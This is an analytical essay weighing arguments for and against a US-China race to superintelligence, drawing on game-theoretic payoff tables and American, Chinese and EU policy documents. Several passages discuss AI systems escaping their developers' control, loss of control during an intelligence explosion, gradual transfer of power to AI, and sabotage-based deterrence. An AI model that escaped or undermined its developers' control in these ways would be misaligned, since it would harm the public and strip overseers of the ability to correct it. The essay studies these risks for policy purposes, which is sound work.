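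Aschenbrenner agrees about theft, and warns that China will match American capabilities unless the laboratories improve their security very soon. But he also expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so fast that a lead of a few months becomes enormous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that developers are most likely to lose control during such an explosion, and that a state that has lost control of its AI has no strategic advantage.

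If Fearon is right, a lead still has military value. For example, Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. But losing the race would not threaten the survival of the United States, which lowers enmity as the race models define it. Fearon's argument does not cover absolute harm, since Fearon claims no considered view on whether AI systems could themselves become a threat.

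### Will China build it anyway?

Aschenbrenner expects China's leaders to mobilise once they see what AI can do, though this doesn't establish what China is trying to do now. China could outbuild the United States, having added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the whole American grid has, and it could steal the algorithms. The argument for racing also depends on the claim that no agreement could stop the race, and Aschenbrenner calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". Nuclear arms control worked in the 1980s because each superpower kept thousands of weapons, so a country that cheated by secretly building more gained little. If a lead of a few months in AI is decisive, a country could win the race by cheating with a secret crash programme.

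Katzke and Futerman think this is the wrong model of the temptation to cheat. In their illustrative trust dilemma, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone is worth 2, racing against a racing rival is worth 1, and holding back alone is worth 0. A state that expects its rival to hold back with probability p gets 10p on average from restraint and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Restraint is better once p is above one ninth (about 11 percent), so inspections could be far from perfect and still support a deal. But this threshold depends on the payoff from racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, p would have to be above 50 percent. If it were worth 11, it would be better than mutual restraint and no amount of trust would be enough, which is in effect Aschenbrenner's view.

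Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with payoffs that a supporter of racing might accept and change them as their argument proceeds. They mean the numbers only as rankings. One country's payoffs are:

| | Racing's supporters | After counting a race's dangers | After doubting a decisive advantage | After counting the benefits of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
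| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the table's second column, which accounts for the dangers of a race, a country still does better by racing whatever its rival does. Doubts about a decisive advantage make racing alone and mutual restraint equally good, and only the benefits of cooperation make restraint better. The case against racing would depend less on those benefits if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had also lowered the payoff for racing alone, since a lone racer can lose control of its system too.

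In every column, a country does better by racing if its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race, because extinction may be much worse than defeat. They think this certainty is unrealistic, since racing gives the rival a reason to race, while a country that holds back can also offer cooperation or threaten penalties. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also think self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

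The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether a state could cheat in secret. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need huge data centres that satellites can see, and to be easy to tell apart from ordinary commercial AI. Aschenbrenner's own forecast supports them on size, since it puts the largest training cluster at about 100 gigawatts. But a state might redirect data centres built for permitted purposes, and Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make a treaty harder to police.

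### How bad would a Chinese victory be?

Earlier dictators needed soldiers and police, who could refuse orders or rebel. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with superintelligence would have near-perfect lie detection and robots that always obey, and might rule permanently. Aschenbrenner's stated reason for preferring democracy is that nobody knows the right values, so societies need to be able to discover and correct their mistakes. The argument does not depend on American values being the right ones.

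Katzke and Futerman share the preference for democracy but doubt that winning would preserve it. A system that could overwhelm foreign armies would give the company, project leader or security agency that controlled it the same power over other Americans. The Constitution separates powers so that each branch can check the others, but only their own goodwill could check the people who controlled a superintelligence. A race makes this more likely because it forces the project to move quickly and in secret. The objection weakens the case for preferring an American victory to a Chinese one, but someone can still think that an American winner might become a tyranny and that a Chinese one almost certainly would.

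How much the gap matters also depends on how bad it is compared with extinction. In another example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which would bring either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A state that considers these equally bad goes ahead, because 10 percent is less than 20. But suppose the 20 percent is made up of a 5 percent chance of loss of control and a 15 percent chance of Chinese dominance. The United States should then hold back if it thinks Chinese dominance is less than a third as bad as extinction.

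Katzke and Futerman recall that when scientists considered whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

### Can a lead buy safety?

Aschenbrenner accepts that a close race would be extremely dangerous. He argues that if the United States led by two months, it would rush through the intelligence explosion for fear of being overtaken. A two-year lead would let it stop for six months to check that its systems were safe, or devote much of its computing power to alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Once its victory was clear, the United States would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for safety rules and limits on proliferation. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, also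 urges the free world to win the race and to avert the existential risks that any winner would still face.

The plan works only if the leader wants to use its lead in this way. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration seeks global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about alignment. In another chapter of the RAND collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage describes how companies have behaved under competition. As of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if others did. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. By 2025 they were allowing a few days or weeks for outside testing, a change Brundage attributes partly to better procedures and partly to competition.

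The American AI companies compete mainly with each other. A two-year American lead over China would not give a company two years to spare if its closest rival were also American. The companies would all have to slow down together, which would require government action or an agreement among them.

Supporters of racing reply that slowing AI down may also slow safety research, because safety researchers need advanced systems to study and hope to use them as automated researchers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer with a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as developers' ability to control AI stays ahead of its capabilities. Tests can warn that capabilities are about to overtake control, but a warning helps only if the developer can stop. If a race also doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation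 of AI before the next arrives. Researchers may well need both advanced systems and time to work with them, in which case Aschenbrenner's pause would help, unlike a race to the finish.

Alignment would also address only one of the five catastrophes that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list. The others are deliberate misuse, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do what their users want. Suppose, for illustration, that each catastrophe had an independent 5 percent chance of happening. The chance of at least one would be about 23 percent, and perfect alignment would reduce it only to about 19 percent. Preventing some of the others would take laws, agreements between governments and changes in institutions, and researchers can't speed these up much by building better AI.

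### The safer-leader argument in numbers

Suppose, as the safer-leader argument holds, that the risk of catastrophe depends on who wins. The following example keeps the chances of winning from the enmity calculation, and its other probabilities are again invented:

| | The country races | It holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it wins | 80% | 40% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it wins | 20% | 10% |
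| Risk of catastrophe if its rival wins | 60% | 50% |
| Total risk of catastrophe | 28% | 34% |

If the country races, the total risk is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 28 percent. If it holds back, the total is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 50 = 34 percent. Racing makes either winner 10 points more dangerous, but it lowers the total because the careless rival wins less often. An official who wants only to prevent a catastrophe, and does not care which country wins, should race, so the absolute-harm framing can support the same policy as the relative-advantage framing.

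Suppose instead that the rival is just as careful, so that the risk is 20 percent under racing and 10 percent under restraint whoever wins. The same official should then hold back. In both cases, racing adds 10 percentage points of risk and moves 40 points of the chance of winning from the rival to the country, so it lowers the total risk only if the rival is more than 10/0.4 = 25 points more dangerous. If racing raised the country's chance of winning only from 40 to 60 percent, the rival would have to be more than 50 points more dangerous, and restraint would be better in the example above. People who argue for racing therefore need to show both that the rival is much more careless and that racing greatly improves the country's chance of winning.

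The example also holds the rival's behaviour fixed. If restraint led the rival to slow down too, reducing the risk from its victory from 50 percent to below 40, holding back would be safer overall. This illustrates Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's objection that racing gives an opponent a reason to race.

The table also leaves out war. If racing added more than about an 8 percent chance of a war as bad as the other catastrophes, and restraint added none, racing would lose its advantage.

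### Would a race start a war?

Katzke and Futerman's warning about war follows from the assumptions behind racing. If superintelligence would be decisive, China has to treat an American project as a threat to its existence. China might attack data centres or chip factories before the project succeeded, hoping to keep the war limited. Aschenbrenner agrees that the incentives to strike first would be "tremendous", and intends the offer to China partly to prevent last-ditch sabotage.

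Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could avoid this danger. China might not understand the implications of superintelligence, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would not need to race either. The project might stay secret, but that is implausible for something so large. China might believe that it could still win, but then the race would be close and leave no time for safety. Spying would erase the American lead if China could steal the technology, and China would have more reason to attack if it could not.

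The same reasoning applies to control. To defeat every rival's army and AI, a system would have to improve extremely fast, which would leave developers little time to adapt their methods of control. A system that powerful would also do the most damage if it escaped. Katzke and Futerman conclude that someone who expects a decisive advantage should worry more about an escape than someone who does not. They take no position on how likely an escape is.

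Rendall and colleagues also warn of war, but are less sure that fear of a rival's AI would lead to a preventive attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country fighting a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and clear signs of an intelligence explosion might provoke a similar response.

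They also describe how war could start without a deliberate plan to stop a rival's project. Faster weapons leave less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker state that is losing ground might let AI make nuclear launch decisions. Two governments might fight because each believed it was ahead. They add that racing might lead to the defeat it was meant to prevent, since at most one side can win and that side might not be the United States.

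Fearon's argument weakens both the case for racing and the case for a preventive attack, because neither side needs to fear for its survival if nuclear deterrence holds. Governments might be afraid anyway. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that decisions to go to war depend on what leaders believe about AI rather than on what it can do. By that reasoning, speeches about a decisive advantage could be dangerous even if no such advantage exists.

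### Speed as a source of stability

In the RAND collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps defends speed without arguing for a decisive American lead. Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the one before artificial general intelligence arrives, when governments do not know what their rivals can do or how they would respond to pressure. Kreps compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster transition would shorten this period. Once the technology existed, governments could use it to forecast how a blockade or sanctions might escalate, and rivals that ran similar simulations would be less likely to misread each other.

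The proposal works only if rivals can follow each other's progress, for instance through published test results, energy use and audits of computing hardware. Kreps admits that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by disclosing more than its rival. Racing also encourages secrecy, as both Rendall and colleagues and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out. Governments may therefore have to choose between speed and openness, though Kreps wants both. Openness could also help governments agree to slow down, since in Fudenberg and Koh's models firms can stop more safely when each can see whether the other has stopped.

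Kreps also assumed in 2025 that full general intelligence was 15 to 30 years away. If the wait is shorter, there is less to gain from reducing it further. In the same collection, Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Brundage thought such fast progress would itself cause crises by disrupting economies, domestic politics and military planning at the same time.

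### Threatened sabotage as an alternative to racing

Fear of a rival's lead can also be an argument against racing. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a deterrence system called mutual assured AI malfunction. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise it, states would respond to any project aimed at superintelligence with covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. Each state could therefore expect its own project to fail and would have little reason to start one.

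The threat could restrain even a government that cared only about its position. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also fear loss of control. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, they recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar thinking could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. Taken literally, the slogan implies enmity above 1, because it means a rival's victory is worse than a catastrophe. By the earlier arithmetic, an official who holds that view has a very strong reason to race, unless the attempt is sure to fail.

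One objection is that nobody would believe the threat. Rendall and colleagues' doubts about preventive attacks apply here too, since a government that threatens to bomb a nuclear power's data centres must persuade its rival that it would take the risk. The threat might become believable once an intelligence explosion was visibly under way, but by then there might be little time to act on it.

Sabotage might also fail. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even powerful states have seldom managed severe, well-aimed cyberattacks, including in wartime, and that an advanced project could use its own AI to find and repair weaknesses. That record predates AI agents that can carry out attacks themselves, and it is uncertain whether such agents will help attackers or defenders more. If they help defenders more, missiles will be the only threat left. The measures Aschenbrenner recommends to protect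 laboratories from theft could also protect them from sabotage, which would weaken the deterrent.

Even successful sabotage might not deter anyone if it stayed secret. Fearon observes that a state whose systems fail cannot always tell an enemy's attack from its own mistake, so it might repair the damage and continue without realising it had been warned. Open attacks would make the warning clear but carry a greater risk of escalation.

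Rivals would also have to agree on what triggers an attack. Nuclear deterrence concerns weapons whose effects both sides understand, while the most dangerous level of AI capability is uncertain and keeps changing. A state might strike because it wrongly believed a data centre was training a forbidden system. Brundage would reduce this danger by having governments first agree on safety standards and ways to check compliance. They would punish violations with trade restrictions or by switching off chips remotely, and a coalition would threaten force only in extreme cases.

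Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that deterrence could delay superintelligence but not prevent it permanently, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers build it without huge data centres. The delay might give researchers time to improve safety, but it might also encourage each state to train its AI to outmanoeuvre human adversaries and seek power over them, which could make the systems harder to control. They do not decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and they regard cooperation as more reliable.

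The doubts about sabotage also weaken part of the case against racing. If nuclear powers would not attack each other's data centres, the threat of attack cannot hold back a race, but a race is also less likely to cause the preventive war that Katzke and Futerman fear. Critics who reject *Superintelligence Strategy* for this reason have to rely more on the danger of losing control or of war through miscalculation.

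## What American and international policy documents treat as the danger

Strategists such as Aschenbrenner list their premises, so critics can attack them one at a time, but governments seldom do this. Many offices have to agree on the wording of an official document, and a sentence about catastrophe can end up beside one about beating China. A reader can tell the two framings apart by asking what danger a document names, who would suffer from it, how the document would measure success and what it calls on the government to do. The last answer usually matters most, because a document can name a danger without committing the government to do anything about it.

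Five American texts mostly describe the danger as a loss of position. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created and Eric Schmidt chaired, published its final report. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published an annual report in November 2024. Vice President JD Vance gave a speech at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The Trump administration released *America's AI Action Plan* that July, and on 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

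Three international texts mostly describe harm that does not depend on who is ahead in AI. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration in England in November 2023. More than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote the second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026. The EU's 2024 AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk".

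| Document | Danger | Who would suffer | Success | What government should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on AI, 2021 | China overtakes the United States | The United States and its allies | A lead over China | Spend more, bring AI into the armed forces, restrict chip-making equipment |
| US-China Commission, 2024 | Loss of leadership in AGI (implied) | The United States | Having AGI first | Fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" |
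| Vance in Paris, 2025 | Heavy regulation; authoritarian states' use of AI | American industry and workers; allies | American AI stays the world's standard | Regulate lightly and avoid authoritarian partners |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | A rival sets the standards and gains the military benefits | The United States and its allies | "Global dominance" | Remove rules, build data centres, speed up adoption and exports |
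| White House order, June 2026 | AI-assisted cyberattacks; theft by adversaries | Agencies, hospitals, banks, utilities | Secure networks and "global AI dominance" | Strengthen defences; test models if developers agree |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Serious, even catastrophic, harm | People everywhere | A shared understanding of the risks | Cooperate on research; write national policies |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Misuse, malfunctions (including loss of control), social disruption | People everywhere | Better evidence for policy | No specific recommendation |
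| EU AI Act, 2024 | Large-scale harm from the most capable models | People and markets in the EU | Developers find and reduce the risks | Make developers test, reduce risks and report accidents |

Documents that describe a graver danger do not necessarily propose stronger action. The Bletchley signatories named the gravest danger in the table but accepted no binding duties, while the two American commissions asked for large new programmes. Only the EU rules allow officials to take a dangerous model off the market.

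### Catastrophe in the race documents

The 2021 commission warned that China could become the world's AI leader within a decade. It called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and closer ties between the military and AI companies, as the journalist Yi-Ling Liu recounts in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. But the commissioners also wanted Washington to declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. An accidental launch would be a disaster for all three countries, whichever had the better AI. On autonomous weapons, however, the commissioners opposed a global ban for fear of falling behind, because nobody could verify it and they expected Russian and Chinese promises to be empty.

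Of the eight documents, the US-China Commission's 2024 proposal is the most purely focused on racing. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners defined AGI as a system that would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task, then proposed multiyear contracts for AI and data-centre companies and top priority for their supplies. They attached no safety condition and, in the terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, assumed complete safety.

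In Paris, Vance opened by saying he would talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, but he still warned of two dangers. He said that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, propaganda and military power. The second warning describes harm to real victims, but his remedy was to keep such regimes from getting ahead. Vance also advised governments to be suspicious when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, since the rules might serve the company. Critics of the race argument have a similar suspicion of companies that ask for deregulation.

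*America's AI Action Plan* opens by placing the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set world standards and collect the economic and military benefits. The plan also addresses catastrophic harm, calling for federal testers to check whether frontier models could help someone carry out cyberattacks or make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It supports research on how models work and how to control them, partly on the argument that this research helps the country win, because armed forces cannot rely on systems that nobody understands.

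If federal testers found that a new American model could help an amateur make a pathogen, nothing in the plan would oblige the developer to delay releasing it. Under the plan, agencies would consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI-related funds, so a state with burdensome rules could lose money. The plan therefore addresses catastrophic risk through testing and research, but its concern with the race determines how much the government may restrict a developer.

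Biosecurity is the exception. The plan would require every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders, which would make sense even if China had no AI industry. This duty is real, but it falls on laboratories that buy DNA rather than on companies that build AI.

The plan rests on a January 2025 order, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which makes it federal policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Dominance is therefore officially a means, and at least one of its ends, human flourishing, does not depend on being ahead of other countries. If a faster race made a catastrophe much more likely, the policy could fail by its own standard. Officials would struggle to foresee that failure,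 because they can track benchmark rankings and market shares but have no comparable measure of how close a catastrophe is. The White House's July 2025 order on exports, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, has the same emphasis on position, and its goals include worldwide adoption of American technology.

### The American orders of 2026

In spring 2026, Trump administration officials feared for national security and the economy because a model from an American company, Anthropic's Mythos, was so good at hacking. Anthropic had not released it to the public. The officials drafted an order under which companies would voluntarily share new models with the government before release, according to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026). Trump postponed signing the order on 21 May, hours before the ceremony.

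Trump said he postponed signing the order because it might "get in the way" of the American lead over China. According to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026), people who knew the plans also gave a less strategic reason, which was that several technology executives could not attend. Both may be true, but a stated reason is not necessarily the real one, even when it comes from the person who made the decision.

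Trump signed an order twelve days later. It directs the National Security Agency (NSA) and other bodies to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, who would get early access to protect critical infrastructure. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) gives the period as up to 30 days before release, but the order's wording concerns release to trusted partners, which could happen well before the public gets the model.

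The tests depend on what a model can do, and a hospital suffers the same harm whether criminals used an American model or a Chinese one. To that extent, the absolute-harm framing shaped the order. The limit on the government's power comes from the relative-advantage framing. Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release, and the opening paragraph credits American leadership partly to a refusal to burden companies with regulation. If the NSA concluded that a model was extremely dangerous, the order would give officials no new power to stop its developer from releasing it.

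The order also covers only part of the danger that absolute-harm writers describe. It deals with hacking and theft in detail but has no provisions on biological weapons or AI systems that escape their developers' control. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes the aim as rapidly deploying the "best and safest tech" to defeat all threats. This wording leaves out cases where the best model is not the safest or where making it safe takes time.

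In September Trump signed another order, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of an era of "Super Intelligence". The order mainly changes vocabulary. Compton (2026) explains in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the phrase is now the federal government's preferred term for AI of any kind. A federal paper on "Super Intelligence" may therefore be about hospital scheduling software rather than the systems that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to deter states from building.

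On the same day, Trump and six AI companies signed a separate voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The journalist Zachary Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Audits could still help the companies slow down together, but only if rivals learned the results.

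### Competition in the absolute-harm documents

The Bletchley Declaration says that the most capable models could cause serious harm, "either deliberate or unintentional", and that countries could best deal with many of the risks together. American and Chinese officials could both sign it because it does not identify either country as the danger. It also commits them to little and leaves open what either government would give up. Each promised research and discussion but kept the right to set its own policy, and the declaration endorses "pro-innovation" regulation that weighs benefits against risks.

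Bengio and colleagues describe the danger more fully but deliberately recommend no particular policy. They divide it into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and wider social disruption. They treat rivalry as a cause of harm, since pressure to release products quickly can lead developers to spend less on testing. A document that framed AI as a race would present the same pressure as a reason to remove rules.

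The EU's AI Act is more concrete. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though the developer can contest this. Its preamble lists loss of control, models that copy themselves and help with developing weapons among the possible risks. Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

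These duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, including a French developer helping Europe catch up with America. The preamble expresses a wish for Europe to be a global leader in trustworthy AI, but this does not affect who must run the tests. Rivalry has more influence on what the law leaves out. The law exempts systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, where fear of a rival is strongest and an accident might be most serious.

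### Does race language hold back regulation?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) examines speeches, hearings, laws and company submissions, mainly from the United States, and finds a recurring argument that the legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters believe an extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk that rules could bring. They want to win first and deal with safety later, from a position of strength.

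Abiri accepts national security as the goal and asks whether deregulation would achieve it. It would do so only if the lead it produced lasted, regulation significantly slowed developers, and an unregulated race left the country safer overall. Abiri rejects all three claims. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months, so a country might give up safeguards for an advantage that soon disappears. Clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. Deregulation could make it easier for enemies to spread disinformation, for small groups to build biological weapons, and for developers to deploy systems they cannot control.

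The argument about short leads is strongest against people who want an ordinary commercial or military advantage. It is weaker against Aschenbrenner, because a narrow gap makes every month more valuable if an intelligence explosion is coming, and Abiri's evidence about past performance cannot show whether one is coming.

Abiri's quotations show that politicians use the race to argue against rules. Senator Ted Cruz, for instance, announced a 2025 hearing by contrasting innovation with "European-style regulations". We can't tell from the quotations how many rules would have passed without this language, because other things have also changed since 2022, including who holds office and how much money companies make from AI.

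Talk of a race with China can help people who already oppose regulation, but it does not guarantee that they win. President Joe Biden insisted that America must lead China in AI, but in 2023 he ordered companies training the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump used much the same language about leadership but revoked the order when he returned to office. In 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and the ban's supporters warned that America would lose to China without it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Abiri sees a similar argument in Beijing, where officials dropped a blanket licensing requirement from their 2023 rules on generative AI but kept security assessments.

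The language may also affect the policy debate in China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said the American plan's first line made life harder for Chinese advocates of safety rules. This is one person's account, but it is plausible, since an official who proposes restraint has a weaker case when the rival government has just announced that it wants dominance.

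### Companies and the race argument

Liu's article draws on *When the Chips are Down* (2026), a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim on how technology companies have promoted the idea of a race with China. The paper traces this idea through advertisements, white papers, testimony and official submissions, and compares it with what the companies wanted at the time.

In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind China. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests,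 would let China take the lead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his stated objection was that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them.

People have also used the same argument to ask for money. Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, later a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI received a $249 million defence contract in 2022. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, much of it in energy companies, chips and data centres. A forecaster who invests based on his own forecast may sincerely believe it, but readers should know that he gains if governments act on it.

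Abiri also examines what companies requested in their submissions for the AI Action Plan. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. It sought a voluntary partnership with the federal government and warned against a patchwork of state laws. Google asked Congress to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic wanted fewer barriers to energy projects and rapid deployment, but also wanted federal agencies to be able to test any powerful system quickly.

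Some later policies resemble what the companies requested in March 2025. Trump signed an order against differing state laws in December 2025, and the June 2026 order made testing voluntary. This does not prove that the companies influenced policy, since Trump had made dominance official policy two months before they filed their submissions, and Google quoted his phrase in its own. The companies may have led officials toward the race argument, or they may have learned which words officials wanted to hear. A stronger test would compare drafts from before and after meetings with companies, or find decisions where officials rejected what the industry wanted.

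Companies in the industry also use the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic has used it to argue for stricter chip controls, and Nvidia for looser ones. The narrative did not come only from opponents of regulation. Liu's list of its influential supporters includes research centres that received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. Liu discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also the main funder of Transformer and supports the centre where Liu works.

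Studies that count cases find extensive company influence in this debate, though they measure different things. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and found that most participants represented the technology industry. Trinity College Dublin's *Big AI's control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat* reports that another group found 249 examples of what it calls corporate capture in 100 articles about the EU law and three AI summits. One of those summits was at Bletchley, so absolute-harm documents are not free of industry influence either. The count measures how often influence appeared in selected articles, not how many laws would have been different without it.

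Companies' positions have also changed with the political climate. *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, from the AI Now Institute, points out that Altman told the Senate in 2023 that regulation was essential, but that OpenAI was lobbying against a modest safety provision fifteen months later. The institute campaigns for stronger regulation of the industry. The change does not show which position was sincere, and Altman might have meant both, since someone can support regulation in general and dislike a particular bill.

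### If the competition is real

The race argument can be true even if companies profit from it. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers. China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030, long before most of the lobbying over frontier models. Officials may also have reached the race argument through their own work. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviews the literature and attributes the framing largely to state actors and policy commentators who see AI as a matter of national security because it has both civilian and military uses.

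Ó hÉigeartaigh takes a harder line in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, saying that American-associated actors almost entirely created the narrative of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance. This claim concerns only that race. China could compete hard for markets and military technology without trying to build superintelligence first, so evidence of ordinary competition does not refute the claim. Even if China is not racing to superintelligence, it does not follow that America can ignore China.

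Regulation also makes companies pay for tests and lawyers, and differing state laws can make them repeat the same work. Much of the research Abiri cites on rules and innovation concerns environmental regulation, which may be a poor guide to software that changes every few months. Abiri also quotes the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who thinks China's lenient rules may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. That could happen only if stricter rules slow companies down at least a little. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses, partly to make compliance easier, though it kept the duties for models with systemic risk.

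How much speed a country loses depends on the kind of rule. Suppose it leads by six months. A compulsory 30-day test before each public release would reduce its lead in released products to about five months, but the lead would not keep shrinking if developers continued their research during the test. A rule that slowed research by 10 percent would shrink the lead by about 1.2 months every year and eliminate it in five years. Someone who wants to preserve the lead has a much stronger reason to oppose the second rule than the first.

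## Whether China is racing to superintelligence

People who want to protect a country's lead in AI assume that a rival is trying to overtake it. When they say that China is racing, they may mean that it wants to lead in AI, that it wants to build superintelligence before anyone else, or that it would use superintelligence to dominate other countries. Public documents clearly show that China wants to lead in AI. The evidence that its government wants to build superintelligence first is thin and mixed, and there is hardly any direct evidence on whether it would use superintelligence to dominate other countries.

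These claims support different policies. If China mainly wants to sell the world its software, the United States has a reason to help its own companies compete. Aschenbrenner's argument for racing through a dangerous transition works only if China is trying to build superintelligence or soon will be. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that supporters of racing seldom argue that the prize is worth provoking China, and more often claim that China would race anyway.

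### China's plans for leadership

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation AI Development Plan. Its goals were for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead the world in some areas by 2025 and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. American fears of losing an AI race date from that year. The plan is good evidence of China's ambition in AI, but it is little evidence of a race to build superintelligence, because few governments were thinking about superintelligence in 2017.

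The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is more informative. Yi-Ling Liu, writing in Transformer, calls it China's most comprehensive blueprint for AI and points out that it never mentions AGI or superintelligence. Its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. The State Council wants AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Such targets suit a technology that spreads through the economy, as electricity did. It would be odd for a government to centre its policy on them if it expected a single system to settle the balance of power before 2030, though it could also be pursuing superintelligence without saying so publicly.

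China also wants to lead in setting the rules for AI. It released its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its own plan. The Chinese plan calls for shared infrastructure, open-source cooperation, risk assessment and a central role for the United Nations. The same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation.

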